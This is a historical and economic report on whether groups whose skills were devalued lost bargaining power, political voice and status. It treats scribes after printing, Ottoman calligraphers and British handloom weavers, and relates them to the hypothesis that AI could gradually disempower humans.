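# What happened to the political power of groups whose skills lost their value

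## What a skill gives its holder: pay, bargaining power, voice and status

Skill devaluation is a fast fall in what others will pay for a skill, because a machine, a cheaper worker or a change in the rules replaces it. The printing press did this to the copying of books by hand in fifteenth-century Europe, and power looms did it to hand weaving in Britain in the early nineteenth century. In the 1870s the Japanese government ended the privileges of the samurai, the country's hereditary warriors, by decree. Economists usually study how such changes affect wages and jobs. The question here is whether the people in the trade also lost bargaining power with employers, influence with rulers and status among their neighbours. The answer bears on a hypothesis called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. The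 hypothesis has precedents if past groups lost their influence once nobody needed their skill, but if many kept it by other means, its defenders have to explain why those means would fail with AI.

A group whose skill loses its value can lose at least three kinds of power. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms by threatening to withhold work or cooperation. Voice is the ability to be heard by those who make rules, through petitions, votes, parties, unions or protest. Status is the respect and social rank that others grant to an occupation or its members. A skill in demand tends to increase all three, but one can rise without the others. In their best years, around 1780 to 1800, British weavers earned well and set their own hours, but they had almost no recognised voice. Fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832, and weavers had no legal right to bargain collectively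 (Acemoglu and Johnson 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*).

Many weavers kept working at home even after the mills came to pay better. The historian E. P. Thompson thought status was a large part of the reason, because a weaver who entered the mill stopped being "a self-motivated man, however poor" and became a servant. David Landes, another historian, attributed the choice to obstinacy and a love of independence. Acemoglu and Johnson accept some of this but add that Lancashire had few other jobs, so the weavers' preference can explain only part of what they did.

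The measured loss also depends on whether one looks at incumbents, the people already in the trade when its value falls, or at their children and later entrants. When the American telephone company AT&T mechanised its exchanges between the world wars, most operators' jobs disappeared. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced the incumbent operators through the census and found that a decade later they were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work. The young women who came after them found clerical and service jobs instead, and their overall employment did not fall.

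Families can recover too, though not always through skill. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) follows white Southern households after the American Civil War ended slavery. By 1870, households that had owned more slaves had lost much more wealth than equally rich households that had owned fewer. Their sons had made up nearly all of the difference by 1900, perhaps helped by marriages and connections among elite families. The parallel is loose because these families lost property rather than a craft. But over a period as long as forty years, a group may recover even though most of the people who suffered the original loss never do.

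### The arithmetic of a bargain

Economists often describe wage setting as the division of a surplus. In the standard version, named after the mathematician John Nash and set out plainly by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020), in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, the wage is a weighted average of what the job is worth and what the worker could get elsewhere. Rearranged, it reads:

**wage = outside option + share × (most the employer would pay − outside option)**

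The outside option is the best a worker can do if the two sides fail to agree. The share is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the worker.

Suppose a weaver's work is worth 20 shillings a week to a merchant, and the weaver could earn 8 elsewhere. The surplus is 12 shillings. If the weaver gets half of it on top of the 8, the wage is 14. If a machine can then do the same work for 10, no merchant will pay the weaver more than that, even though the weaver is as skilled as before and the cloth may sell for just as much. The surplus shrinks to 2 and the wage falls to 9. If the machine's cost drops below 8, merchants will no longer pay what the weaver could earn elsewhere, and the job disappears.

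The threat of walking out also loses its force. Before the machine, a weaver who left cost the merchant 6 shillings a week, the difference between 20 and 14. Afterwards, the merchant can run the machine for 10 shillings instead of paying a weaver 9, and so loses only 1 shilling a week.

In the university lecture course *Labor Economics B*, Kudoh (2025) uses "bargaining power" for two different terms in this formula, the share and the fallback that makes a threat credible. The difference matters in practice. Suppose a union raises the weaver's share from one half to three quarters. In the old trade, this raises the wage by 3 shillings, from 14 to 17. With the machine in place, it adds only half a shilling. A union that can only raise the share then has little to gain, but one that can keep the machine out or tax its use can affect the employer's ceiling, where the whole 10 shillings are at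 stake.

The outside option may fall at the same time. If the machine puts thousands of weavers out of work at once, they crowd into the same few other jobs, and their outside option might fall from 8 to 4, which would make the wage 7. This is one reason the same invention can ruin workers in a town with one trade but only inconvenience those in a city with many.

The formula is more reliable for identifying where bargaining power can come from than for predicting wages. Jäger and colleagues tested one part of it using four large reforms of unemployment benefit in Austria. A higher benefit improves the worker's fallback, so the standard model predicts that wages will rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefit. The estimated rise was less than one cent, even among low-paid workers and those likely to be out of work for long. One possible explanation is that neither side seriously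 expects the talks to end with the worker leaving the job. Bargaining power would then depend on how well each side can hold out during the dispute, so a strike fund may help a worker more than a vacancy in the next town. The Austrian result concerns only the fallback, whereas a machine mostly changes the other term in the formula, the most an employer would pay.

### Why output per worker can rise while wages fall

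Machinery that lets each worker produce more does not necessarily help workers in the end. David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he changed his mind within two years. Acemoglu and Johnson explain the error by distinguishing average productivity, which is total output divided by the number of workers, from marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add to output. Employers decide whether to hire, and at what wage, based on marginal productivity.

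In a hypothetical workshop, ten hand weavers make cloth worth 200 shillings a week, or 20 each on average. An eleventh weaver with an eleventh loom would add about 20 more. The owner then installs power looms that four people can tend, and output doubles to 400 shillings, or 100 per worker. A fifth worker would have no loom to tend and might add 5 shillings' worth of sweeping and carrying. Average output per worker has risen fivefold, but the amount an extra worker would add has fallen by three quarters.

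The usual presumption that output per worker and the marginal product of labour move together comes from the Cobb-Douglas function, a formula common in economics textbooks. It gives output as Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the state of technology. The marginal product of labour is then (1−a) × Y/L, a fixed fraction of output per worker, so the two rise in proportion. But automation can change the fraction. If output per worker rises from 100 to 140 while the fraction drops from 0.7 to 0.4, the marginal product falls from 70 to 56. When employers pay workers their marginal product, the fraction is also the labour share, the part of income paid for work rather than to owners of capital.

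Acemoglu and Johnson describe two ways in which labour can regain its value. The first is that automating one activity may create a shortage of workers in the next. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by the mid-1790s, and the abundant cheap yarn created work for many hand weavers until weaving was mechanised too. The second, more powerful way is through new tasks that need people. Railways and heavy industry brought such work in repair, design and clerking, but in Britain it did not become widespread until after about 1850, too late for most of those who had needed it in 1820. Even then, the two economists argue, wages rose partly because workers were gaining votes and unions with which to press for a share of the gains.

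New tasks are still appearing. In 2011–2023, 18% of American workers held jobs introduced since 1970, according to the MIT Stone Center's research summary *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026). The full study of the same title, by Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), finds that these jobs pay a premium because few people yet have the expertise, and that the premium shrinks as the expertise spreads. The jobs go disproportionately to younger and better-educated workers, even within the same occupation and industry. So new work can restore the value of labour in general without helping incumbent workers much.

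Most machines take over only part of a job. Autor and Thompson (2025) show in *Expertise* that the effect on pay and employment depends on which part. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly simpler tasks and were left with problem-solving that fewer people could do. Between 1980 and 2018 the number of American bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay rose from about $13 an hour to $18. Inventory clerks lost the expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Over the same period their number nearly tripled, to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14.30 an hour to $12.40.

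The accounting clerks became scarcer, which helps them bargain with employers. If the inventory clerks' growing numbers help them at all, they help in elections. It is not obvious which group is worse off politically.

### Power that does not rest on the skill

*The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) divides structural power, which comes from a worker's place in the economy, into two kinds. Marketplace power depends on rare skills, low unemployment or another source of income. Workplace power is the ability to cause disruption, and it need not depend on skill. Assembly lines replaced much craft work, but they also let individual workers stop a whole factory with little effort. People outside factories can cause similar disruption by blocking roads. The paper's cases include Uganda's self-employed minibus and motorcycle-taxi drivers, who organised successfully despite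 having little influence on government.

Organisation is another resource, and it can make up for a weak market position, though Schmalz and colleagues add that it cannot fully replace a strong one. Legal rights, such as a right to collective bargaining, may remain effective after market position and membership have both declined. Allies and public sympathy can help those who have little else. Beyond trade unions, property and the vote are also resources. Property gives its owner an income and social standing even after the owner's craft has lost its value. A vote still counts the same if the voter's wage falls from 20 shillings to 9.

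None of these is fully protected from the market. Union dues come out of wages, and a legislature can repeal a right it has granted. But they may decline more slowly than the skill's value does, and a group can use that time to secure something better.

The law grants some of these resources, while others exist regardless of the law. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, call the first kind de jure power and the second de facto power, or, in plainer words, formal and informal power. Formal power includes the vote, a charter or a legal right to bargain. Informal power, in their definition, comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to solve the collective action problem, in which everyone in a group gains if the group acts, but each member would rather leave the burden and danger to the others. Small groups solve this problem more easily, so a large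 trade whose members work alone at home is at a disadvantage.

Their model explains how a group can lose formal power yet keep much of its influence. A small landed elite and a mass of citizens compete in every period, and the winner decides how the labour market works in that period and who holds formal power in the next. Democracy gives the citizens an advantage. The elite respond by spending more on influence, through bribery, control of parties or hired force, because they now have more to win back. In the simplest version, the extra spending exactly cancels the citizens' advantage, and laws that hold wages down are as likely under democracy as without it. This result depends on the model's assumptions. When democracy can limit bribery and violence, the extra spending offsets only part of the advantage, and a large enough advantage for the citizens can make democracy permanent. Informal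 power can also change who holds formal power, as in the same economists' earlier argument that elites extend the vote when they fear revolution.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main illustration is the planters of the American South. Of 236 families in the planter elite of five Alabama counties in 1850, 110 were still in it ten years later, and 101 in 1870, after defeat and abolition. The planters had lost their slaves and, for a time, much of their formal power, but they had kept the land. They used it together with vagrancy laws, a ban on "enticing" workers away from their employers, and Klan terror to hold on to a cheap labour force. Acemoglu and Robinson say that they offer such cases to illustrate the model, not to test it. Unlike weavers or clerks, the planters had never owed their position to a skill of their own. The example supports the narrower point that a group that keeps its main asset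 can survive a drastic change in its legal position.

### Which groups left a record

This report compares groups, from scribes to workers facing AI in 2026, whose pay, politics and standing historians or economists have documented well enough to follow. Some lost nearly everything and others did not, which allows useful contrasts. But the groups are a poor sample, because people remember trades that rioted, petitioned or starved, while a trade whose older members retired and whose younger ones found other jobs leaves few traces outside a census.

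*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses records covering the whole Swedish population to follow people who in 1985 worked in occupations that later shrank sharply. Its main test for such a decline was a fall in American employment of at least a quarter. Compared with similar workers in other occupations, these people lost on average only 2 to 5% of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013, and many had changed occupation. The third who had earned least within their occupation lost 8 to 11%. Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining may have limited the losses, although the same economists found similarly modest, if less precise, losses in the United States. These results suggest that the handloom weavers are closer to an extreme than to the typical case, but the study measures only earnings and employment, not voice or status.

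The surviving records are also slanted. Much of the official evidence on the weavers exists because they were petitioning Parliament for help, and petitioners have reason to emphasize their troubles. Here Acemoglu and Johnson can point to witnesses who had no sympathy for the weavers but reported the same decline. For other groups, only their own complaints survive, or only the opinions of people who looked down on them.

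A dozen cases are too few to show which sources of power protected a group. Organisation, legal rights, votes, property, allies and the capacity to disrupt are six possible sources. If each is simply present or absent, there are 64 combinations, and a dozen cases can cover at most twelve. The groups also differ in century, country, size and speed of decline. If a group that owned land kept its influence and one that owned none did not, land may have been the reason, but so may any of the other differences between them. A dozen cases can still refute a claim that something always happens. For example, a single group that kept its political voice after its skill lost its value is enough to show that groups in that position do not always lose their voice.

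## Scribes after the printing press, 1450–1800

When Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, Europeans who wrote for a living did several jobs. Monks copied religious books as part of their duties, and lay copyists in the towns made books for sale. Notaries and scriveners drew up contracts, wills and deeds. Secretaries wrote the letters and kept the records of princes and bishops. Printing threatened the copyists because it reproduced existing texts cheaply. It was of little use for producing a single contract, and it could not replace the notary who vouched for the document.

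### The tasks that printing took over

The value of book copyists' skills fell steeply. According to Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023), a popular history, three men in the 1470s could print 300 copies of a book in three months, which would have taken one scribe three lifetimes. If a working life lasted forty years, the scribe would have spent nearly five months on each copy, which is more plausible for a long volume than for a school grammar. By 1500 book prices had fallen by more than two thirds. In the bargaining formula, the most a customer would pay for a plain handwritten copy had dropped towards the price of a printed one.

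Monks had less to lose from printing than scribes who lived by selling copies, and they had given up their lead in book production long before Gutenberg. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) dates that change to the thirteenth century, when the new universities began producing books on a large scale. Only about twenty monasteries set up presses, according to History of Knowledge's *Learning from Early Printed Books* (2019). The first, at Marienthal near Mainz, issued 21 editions between 1474 and 1484. Lay producers came to make most religious books.

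Much copying was never paid work. The reference site History of Information describes a Latin-German dictionary that survives in about 250 fifteenth-century manuscripts, many of them signed by students who had apparently written out their own copies. The same dictionary went through nearly four dozen printed editions before 1501. Printing spared these students the copying and took no income from them, so fewer people lost their livelihoods to printing than the drop in handwritten books suggests.

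When documents combined a fixed text with details that changed each time, printing replaced only the repetitive copying. In 1454 and 1455 printers in Mainz produced indulgences, certificates by which the Church remitted punishment for sins, with blanks for the buyer's name and the date. An authorised clerk still had to fill these in by hand. Computers later had a similar effect on the work of American accounting clerks.

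Printing even created work for people with good handwriting. Ludovico degli Arrighi, a copyist who also wrote for the papal chancery in Rome, published one of the first printed handwriting manuals, dated 1522, and then opened a press. Manuscripts also remained useful for texts that printers were afraid to print. Coşgel and colleagues, drawing on the historian Harold Love, note that subversive political tracts circulated mainly in handwritten form for centuries after printing spread.

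### What the copyists asked for

On 12 May 1472 the scribes and illuminators of Genoa petitioned the city council to restrain "strangers who print volumes". History of Information's *Scribes in Genoa Attempt to Block Competition from Printers* explains that they wanted only to stop German printers from producing breviaries, missals, books of hours and grammars, which were the specialities of a local workshop run by the bookseller Bartolomeo Lupoto. Whatever the council replied, Lupoto soon adapted by selling printed books with hand-painted decoration, which could keep illuminators in work but did not help the scribes who used to write out the text.

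The attack in Venice was much broader. Filippo de Strata, a Benedictine monk and scribe on the island of Murano, asked Doge Nicolò Marcello in 1473 or 1474 to suppress printing. In this address and in a poem about twenty years later, he called the press a "whore" and the printers "asses", according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*. He also accused printed books of corrupting their readers. History of Information considers this charge exaggerated, since Venetian printers at the time mostly issued respectable classical authors, and suggests that cheap competition bothered him more. His continued complaints two decades later suggest that no doge had granted his request.

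Venice had come close to restricting printing, though for a printer's benefit. In 1469 the government gave Johannes of Speyer, who introduced printing to the city, a five-year monopoly. He died within months, the government did not renew the privilege for his brother, and other printers quickly moved in. Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of legal documents, argues that Venice would never have become Europe's fastest-growing publishing centre if the monopoly had lasted all five years. Its early end probably hurt Venetian copyists more than de Strata's arguments could have helped them.

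Johannes Trithemius, abbot of the German monastery of Sponheim, is the best-known defender of copying, but he did not ask any government for help. In *In Praise of Scribes*, written in 1492, he urged monks to keep copying because the work was a form of devotion and kept them from idleness. He also argued that parchment might last a thousand years and printed paper perhaps two hundred. He did not object to printing itself, and two years later he had the book printed in Mainz to reach more readers.

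The Paris scribes' guild is the only one in Europe with a reputation for having held printing back. Coşgel and colleagues write that the scribes delayed it by twenty years, but they cite no source. Paris got its first press in 1470, when two scholars at the Sorbonne invited German printers to the city. Venice's first printer had arrived only a year earlier, so the date alone is not evidence of a delay.

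Copyists had little power once a city had printers, because a copyist who refused to work inconvenienced hardly anyone. Europe's political divisions weakened them further, since a printer whom one city turned away could move the business to another. Coşgel and colleagues count more than 110 presses in western Europe by 1480.

### The London scriveners

London's scriveners, who drew up legal documents, were a separate trade from the city's book copyists long before printing arrived, so printing did not push them into legal work. By 1373 the scriveners, known as the "writers of the court letter", had rules of their own. In 1403 the book copyists joined the illuminators and bookbinders in the guild that became the Stationers' Company.

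In 1557 the Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the old guild of the copyists whom printing had displaced, legal control over printing throughout most of England. By then, however, the company's leading members were printers and booksellers. An organisation can survive a change of technology, and even profit from it, without doing much for the people who used to belong to it.

The scriveners obtained a royal charter in 1617. It strengthened their company's control over who could draw up legal documents for pay in the City of London, and over the training and conduct of those who did. The charter therefore protected a right to practise, which would have kept its value even if handwriting had become much cheaper. Newspaper printers' unions later tried to secure something similar by contract.

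Legal work also led scriveners into finance. Because they wrote bonds and mortgages, they knew who had money to lend and who needed to borrow, and many began to arrange loans and hold deposits. Robert Clayton, who had trained in a scrivener's office, probably gained more wealth and political influence than almost any book copyist ever had. He built up a large banking business, became Lord Mayor of London in 1679 and sat in Parliament.

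The scriveners lost some of their work to other professionals. Goldsmiths took over much of the banking. Attorneys challenged the Scriveners' Company's claim that only its members could prepare property deeds in the City of London, and in 1760 they won the right to do so without joining. The notaries among the scriveners kept their own monopoly in the City until Parliament abolished it in 1999.

### Why Ottoman printing came late

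In the Ottoman Empire, copyists kept the market for Muslim books almost to themselves until the eighteenth century. Jewish refugees from Spain set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, and an Armenian press followed in 1567. But no Muslim ran a press for books in Ottoman Turkish, which used the Arabic script, until İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam and court official, received the sultan's permission in 1727.

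Coşgel and colleagues explain the sultans' delay in adopting the printing press by their interest in tax revenue. They argue that a ruler wants to maximise this revenue, and that people pay more readily when they believe the ruler has a right to collect it. Religious scholars fostered much of that belief through sermons and legal opinions. Their authority depended on teaching in person, with students reading a text aloud until the teacher judged that they had understood it. Cheap books would have threatened that authority by letting people learn without the scholars. A general dislike of new technology cannot account for the delay, because the sultans adopted firearms quickly.

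In the model, the ruler's revenue is

**revenue = β₀ × S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)**

S₀ is the economic surplus without the new technology, and β₀ is the baseline share that the ruler collects. θ measures how much use of the technology the ruler allows, from 1 (no use) to θ\* (full use). γ is the technology's effect on legitimacy, and it is negative if the technology undermines the ruler. When γ is above −1/θ\*, the larger surplus outweighs any loss of legitimacy, and the ruler allows full use. When γ is below −1, the best policy is to allow no use. Between those values, revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ. For example, if full use would triple the surplus and γ is −0.5, the ruler does best to allow only enough use to double the surplus.

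On this account, European rulers had relied less on the Church for legitimacy since the late thirteenth century, so printing did little to weaken them. Ottoman sultans came to rely less on religious leaders later. By the eighteenth century, a few families dominated the religious hierarchy and its local reputation had suffered, while provincial notables had become more useful to the sultan, who then permitted printing.

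This model does not include copyists. If it is right, the sultans protected them for nearly three centuries as a side effect of protecting the scholars' control of teaching. That protection would last only as long as the scholars remained valuable to the sultans, whatever the copyists did.

The argument depends on the sultans having restricted printing, and the evidence that they did is thin. Many histories report that Bayezid II banned it in the 1480s and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz 2017) treats this as a rumour that began in early modern Europe. According to the historian Ann Blair (2023), Schwartz found evidence for only two of four supposed decrees against printing, and neither was a ban. One, from 1588, barred officials from obstructing European merchants who were selling Arabic books. The other was Müteferrika's permit. Schwartz traced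 the story of the ban to André Thevet, a French traveller who knew no Arabic and offered no evidence when he published it in 1584.

Coşgel and colleagues concede that nobody has established the authenticity of the ban. They still infer a severe restriction, partly from the promise in the 1727 decree that printing would be "unveiled like a bride". Schwartz reads the same decree as something Müteferrika used to promote his press. A narrower rule may well have existed. In *The Müteferrika Press*, Sabev (2025) also finds no archival trace of the general ban, but he cites several travellers and a Jewish book collector's letter of 1634 as evidence that non-Muslim printers in Istanbul could not use Arabic type. Even that rule may have had exceptions. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes woodblock-printed poll-tax receipts from the 1690s, which were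 either official forms or forgeries.

Without a general ban, weak demand becomes a serious rival explanation. In Istanbul in the 1670s, the French scholar Antoine Galland saw a bookseller struggling to sell a handsome edition of Avicenna's medical textbook, printed in Rome, even though handwritten copies cost far more. Sabev adds that the press, set up by the Medici family, still had 810 unsold copies of it in the eighteenth century, along with 1,967 copies of a commentary on Euclid. European editions of Arabic works were often full of errors, and many Muslims thought a printed Qur'an improper.

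Müteferrika's own sales are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Formation of Ottoman Print Culture (1726-1746)* (Sabev, 2019) calculates from the inventory of his estate that he printed between 10,000 and 11,000 books and had sold about 70% of them by his death in 1747. Those were respectable sales for a new and expensive product, but apart from one edition in the 1750s, the press then stood idle until 1784. Such a small market could explain why printing started late, so the late start does not prove that printing was restricted. The legitimacy argument could still be right, because restrictions may themselves have kept the number of readers small.

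### How much influence the calligraphers had

Contemporaries believed that the copyists mattered to the Ottoman government. Paul Rycaut, an English observer writing in 1668, thought the Ottomans forbade printing because they feared the spread of learning, but he also mentioned concern for the many people who lived by copying. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who spent eleven months in Istanbul in 1679–80, denied that printing was prohibited and attributed its absence entirely to concern for the copyists' livelihood. If he was right, the copyists had enough informal power to keep out a competitor without a law. But both men were foreigners trying to explain why printing was absent, and neither described a demand that the copyists had made.

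Calligraphers, who wrote the finest copies, had a prominent guild. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, doubts that calligraphers and religious scholars were enemies of print. Four former senior religious officials proofread for Müteferrika, and Sabev finds religious functionaries among his customers. Older histories had called the guild's opposition the main obstacle to Müteferrika's press, and European travellers had passed on a rumour that six thousand angry copyists gathered to destroy it.

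The strongest sign that copyists were protected is that the ruling permitting the press excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and commentary on the Qur'an. Sabev regards this as a compromise that left the copyists' main business undisturbed. The exclusion covered much of the demand for books, since the estates of Istanbul book owners show that most owned chiefly religious works. The nineteenth-century Ottoman historian Ahmed Cevdet attributed the exclusion to a fear that pressing sacred words under a machine would dishonour them, so the copyists may have benefited from religious concerns rather than won the concession themselves.

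Either way, the scribes gained time, and the next technology, lithography, needed their skills. It reached Istanbul in 1831 and reproduced handwritten pages from a stone, so every lithographed book began with a calligrapher's work. Başaran names calligraphers who worked for several lithographic presses, taught in the new state schools, drew models for metal type and wrote the lettering for banknotes. People went on copying and selling manuscripts into the twentieth century. None of the calligraphers of the 1830s had been working in 1727, but the trade had survived long enough for them to enter it.

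### Staying in power or changing jobs

The London scriveners kept their status and legal privileges, but printing had not devalued their skill, so their case cannot show how a group holds on to power after its skill loses its value. It is evidence that a machine can ruin one kind of writer without harming another. Court secretaries were safe from the press for a similar reason, although a ruler could still abolish what they had trained for, as China did to its scholars in 1905 by ending the civil service examinations.

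European book copyists are the best test case, and nothing suggests that they kept any collective power. They had little to begin with, and the appeals from Genoa and Murano did not stop the printers. Some individuals did very well by changing jobs. Peter Schöffer, who had copied books in Paris in 1449, became Gutenberg's assistant and then one of the leading printers in Germany. But Schöffer, Lupoto and Arrighi are known today because they succeeded, and there is no census data on what happened to ordinary copyists, as there is for telephone operators. Literate copyists had unusually good alternatives, since courts, merchants and governments all needed people who could write, but it is unknown how many took such work.

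Of the scribes in this period, Ottoman calligraphers came closest to keeping their position. They had a guild, readers who wanted the Quran in handwriting, and possibly the sympathy of the government. But the printing press arrived late in the empire and under restrictions, so their skill kept its value for most of the period.

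## Handloom weavers in Britain, 1780–1850

Around 1800, British cotton merchants supplied yarn to weavers and paid them by the piece to weave it at home on hand-operated looms. Spinning machines had made yarn so cheap that merchants struggled to find enough weavers. The number of cotton handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806, and in the best years some earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. By the 1830s, many worked fourteen hours a day or more for about 6 shillings a week. The weavers protested for half a century, whereas book copyists had made only a few scattered appeals to their rulers. Parliament questioned the weavers so often that historians can follow their politics as well as their pay.

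The statistician George Henry Wood compiled the fullest figures in 1910. The table reproduces them from Acemoglu and Johnson, along with estimates of the number of power looms, the machines that wove cloth in factories. Pay is in old pence, at 12 to the shilling.

| Year | Weavers' weekly pay (pence) | Handloom weavers | Factory weaving workers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 240 | 184,000 | few | – |
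| 1813 | – | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 99 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830–31 | 75 | 240,000 | 56,000 | – |
| 1833 | – | 213,000 | 75,000 | at least 100,000 |
| 1850 | – | 40,000 | – | – |

Weavers' pay fell by nearly three fifths between 1806 and 1820. They went from earning twice as much as workers in cotton factories to earning a fifth less. According to a parliamentary committee of 1835, a week's earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 but 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Individual earnings differed widely from Wood's averages, which also understate the loss because weavers responded to lower piece rates by working longer.

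### Why so few left

While pay was collapsing, the trade gained 56,000 people. Plain weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little, so it attracted people who had no better work, including many Irish migrants. Families already in the trade put more of their members to work. Each weaver also made more cloth to earn the same money, which added to the glut and lowered the piece rate further. The fall in pay thus increased the supply of labour, whereas it would normally drive people out of a trade until the remaining workers were scarce enough to earn more.

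Leaving handloom weaving was much harder than entering it. In 1820 factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving, and their owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Spinning was already mechanised, and farming had workers to spare. Speaking for the weavers in 1835, the Scottish MP John Maxwell said that other trades had formed unions partly to keep their numbers down. According to Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, he said these unions pitied the weavers but would not admit them, for fear of sinking to the same condition.

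Once factory work expanded, the number of weavers fell quickly, from 227,000 in 1832 to 53,000 in 1847. It is unclear how many of them had found other work and how many had died without being replaced. Thompson believed that poverty killed many of them early. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*, which sympathises with this view, concedes that historians have done surprisingly little archival work to test it.

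### How much the power loom explains

Most of the collapse in handloom weavers' wages came when there were still few power looms, although the usual explanation is that the power loom caused it. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), for example, says that the power loom spread between 1800 and 1820 and that weavers' wages collapsed as a result.

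The early machines were also slow. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that a good hand weaver averaged 65 passes of the shuttle (picks) a minute, allowing for stoppages, while the first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, averaged 35. By about 1820 power looms were as fast as hand weavers. If each power loom ran 12 to 14 hours a day, six days a week, and a hand weaver worked the 47.5 hours a week that Allen assumes, the 14,150 power looms of 1820 did the work of 21,000 to 25,000 people. That is about a tenth of the number of hand weavers, and the share would be smaller if hand weavers were by then working longer hours.

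Allen's calculations suggest that early power looms were not much cheaper to run than hand looms, so a small number of them is unlikely to have set the price of cloth. Horrocks's loom made money only because factories ran it for long hours, hired women at low wages, and used a second machine to stiffen the yarn beforehand, which let one person mind two looms. Even then, it had to run at 36 to 38 picks a minute to earn a normal profit at the prices of 1800–14, when hand weavers were expensive. If hand weavers had earned only as much as building labourers, cloth would have been cheaper and the power loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute, a speed it did not reach until around 1820. Hand weavers' high pay had made the power loom worth developing, but the machine became harder to sell as their pay fell. In Ulster, where labour was cheaper still, linen manufacturers kept using hand looms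 through the 1840s and changed over only after famine and emigration had raised wages.

In the bargaining formula, the power loom of 1820 capped what a merchant would pay a weaver at roughly a labourer's wage. Building labourers then earned about 160 pence for six days, and weavers earned 99. The comparison is rough, because Allen models a good full-time weaver and Wood's figure is for an ordinary one. But it suggests that something besides the power loom had pushed weavers' pay well below that cap.

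War was one such cause. Cotton goods made up 42% of British exports by value in 1814–16, so weavers depended on foreign customers. In February 1808, with much of Europe closed to British trade, people in Oldham petitioned the Commons about what they called an unprecedented fall in wages, according to Hansard. In a handbill that May, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, weavers and other inhabitants of nearby Royton blamed the war for their distress. In the 1813 *Petition of the Cotton Spinners, &c. of Stockport*, also in Hansard, merchants and manufacturers described their weavers as "most inadequately paid" and blamed a 50% rise in the price of raw cotton.

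A new slump followed the peace. Near Colne in Lancashire, the weekly earnings of a weaving family of six fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to 27 in 1816. Near Oldham, a weaver's pay for a 63-hour week dropped to 6 shillings and 6 pence in 1817 but recovered to 10 shillings by 1819, although the number of power looms was growing rapidly. Pay in these years was therefore following the state of trade more closely than the number of machines.

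The power loom explains why the recovery did not last. From 1822 new designs made the machines faster, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them. The most a merchant would pay for handwork kept falling, eventually below what people could live on. Allen blames the machine for the weavers' poverty but dates the collapse mainly to the 1820s, when this explanation is much stronger. Before then, the weavers had lost most of their bargaining power because markets closed and the number of weavers grew.

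Better organisation might have slowed the earlier fall, since the machine could not yet replace many people. But a union would have had to limit entry to a trade that people practised in thousands of cottages and could learn quickly. Mule spinners, who ran the large spinning machines in the factories, found this easier. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 also made it a crime for workers to act together over pay. The Acts applied to employers too, but the government did not enforce them against employers, and factory owners openly agreed not to hire each other's former workers.

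### From petitions to riots

The weavers first turned to Parliament together with their employers. In Hansard for 1804, the MP George Rose recalls that an earlier law for settling pay disputes in the cotton trade had begun with a joint petition from weavers and masters. The law worked badly, and according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, an amending act of 1804 was no more successful.

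In 1807 the weavers asked for a legal minimum wage, in a petition that reportedly carried 130,000 signatures. That would be seven for every ten weavers in Wood's count for the previous year. Rose, by then a minister, moved for a bill in May 1808 but told the Commons that he did not believe in it. He said he was acting to oblige the weavers and with the consent of their employers. Nearly every speaker recorded in Hansard opposed him. One MP argued that high wages had drawn too many people into the trade and that a minimum would attract more. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer, blamed the closed foreign markets and predicted that masters would dismiss the weavers they could no longer afford. Rose withdrew the proposal without a vote. The Chancellor of the Exchequer thought it better for the weavers to be disappointed after a discussion than without one.

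Weavers around Manchester went on strike. In February 1809 Lancashire cotton workers petitioned again, and according to Hansard, one MP wanted to dismiss their request at once to spare them false hope. The House instead left it "on the table", which in practice meant doing nothing. That year Parliament awarded £10,000 to Edmund Cartwright, the clergyman who had patented the first power loom, because others had infringed his patents. Cartwright had spent about £30,000 on the machine, and Parliament accepted that it could compensate him for that loss.

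In 1812, weavers in the Glasgow area went to court under an old law that let magistrates set wages, and persuaded the magistrates to approve a list of prices for their work. Employers refused to pay those prices. Tens of thousands of weavers stopped work, and the authorities jailed the strike's leaders. Parliament responded in 1813 by repealing the law, which ended the weavers' formal power to have magistrates set their wages.

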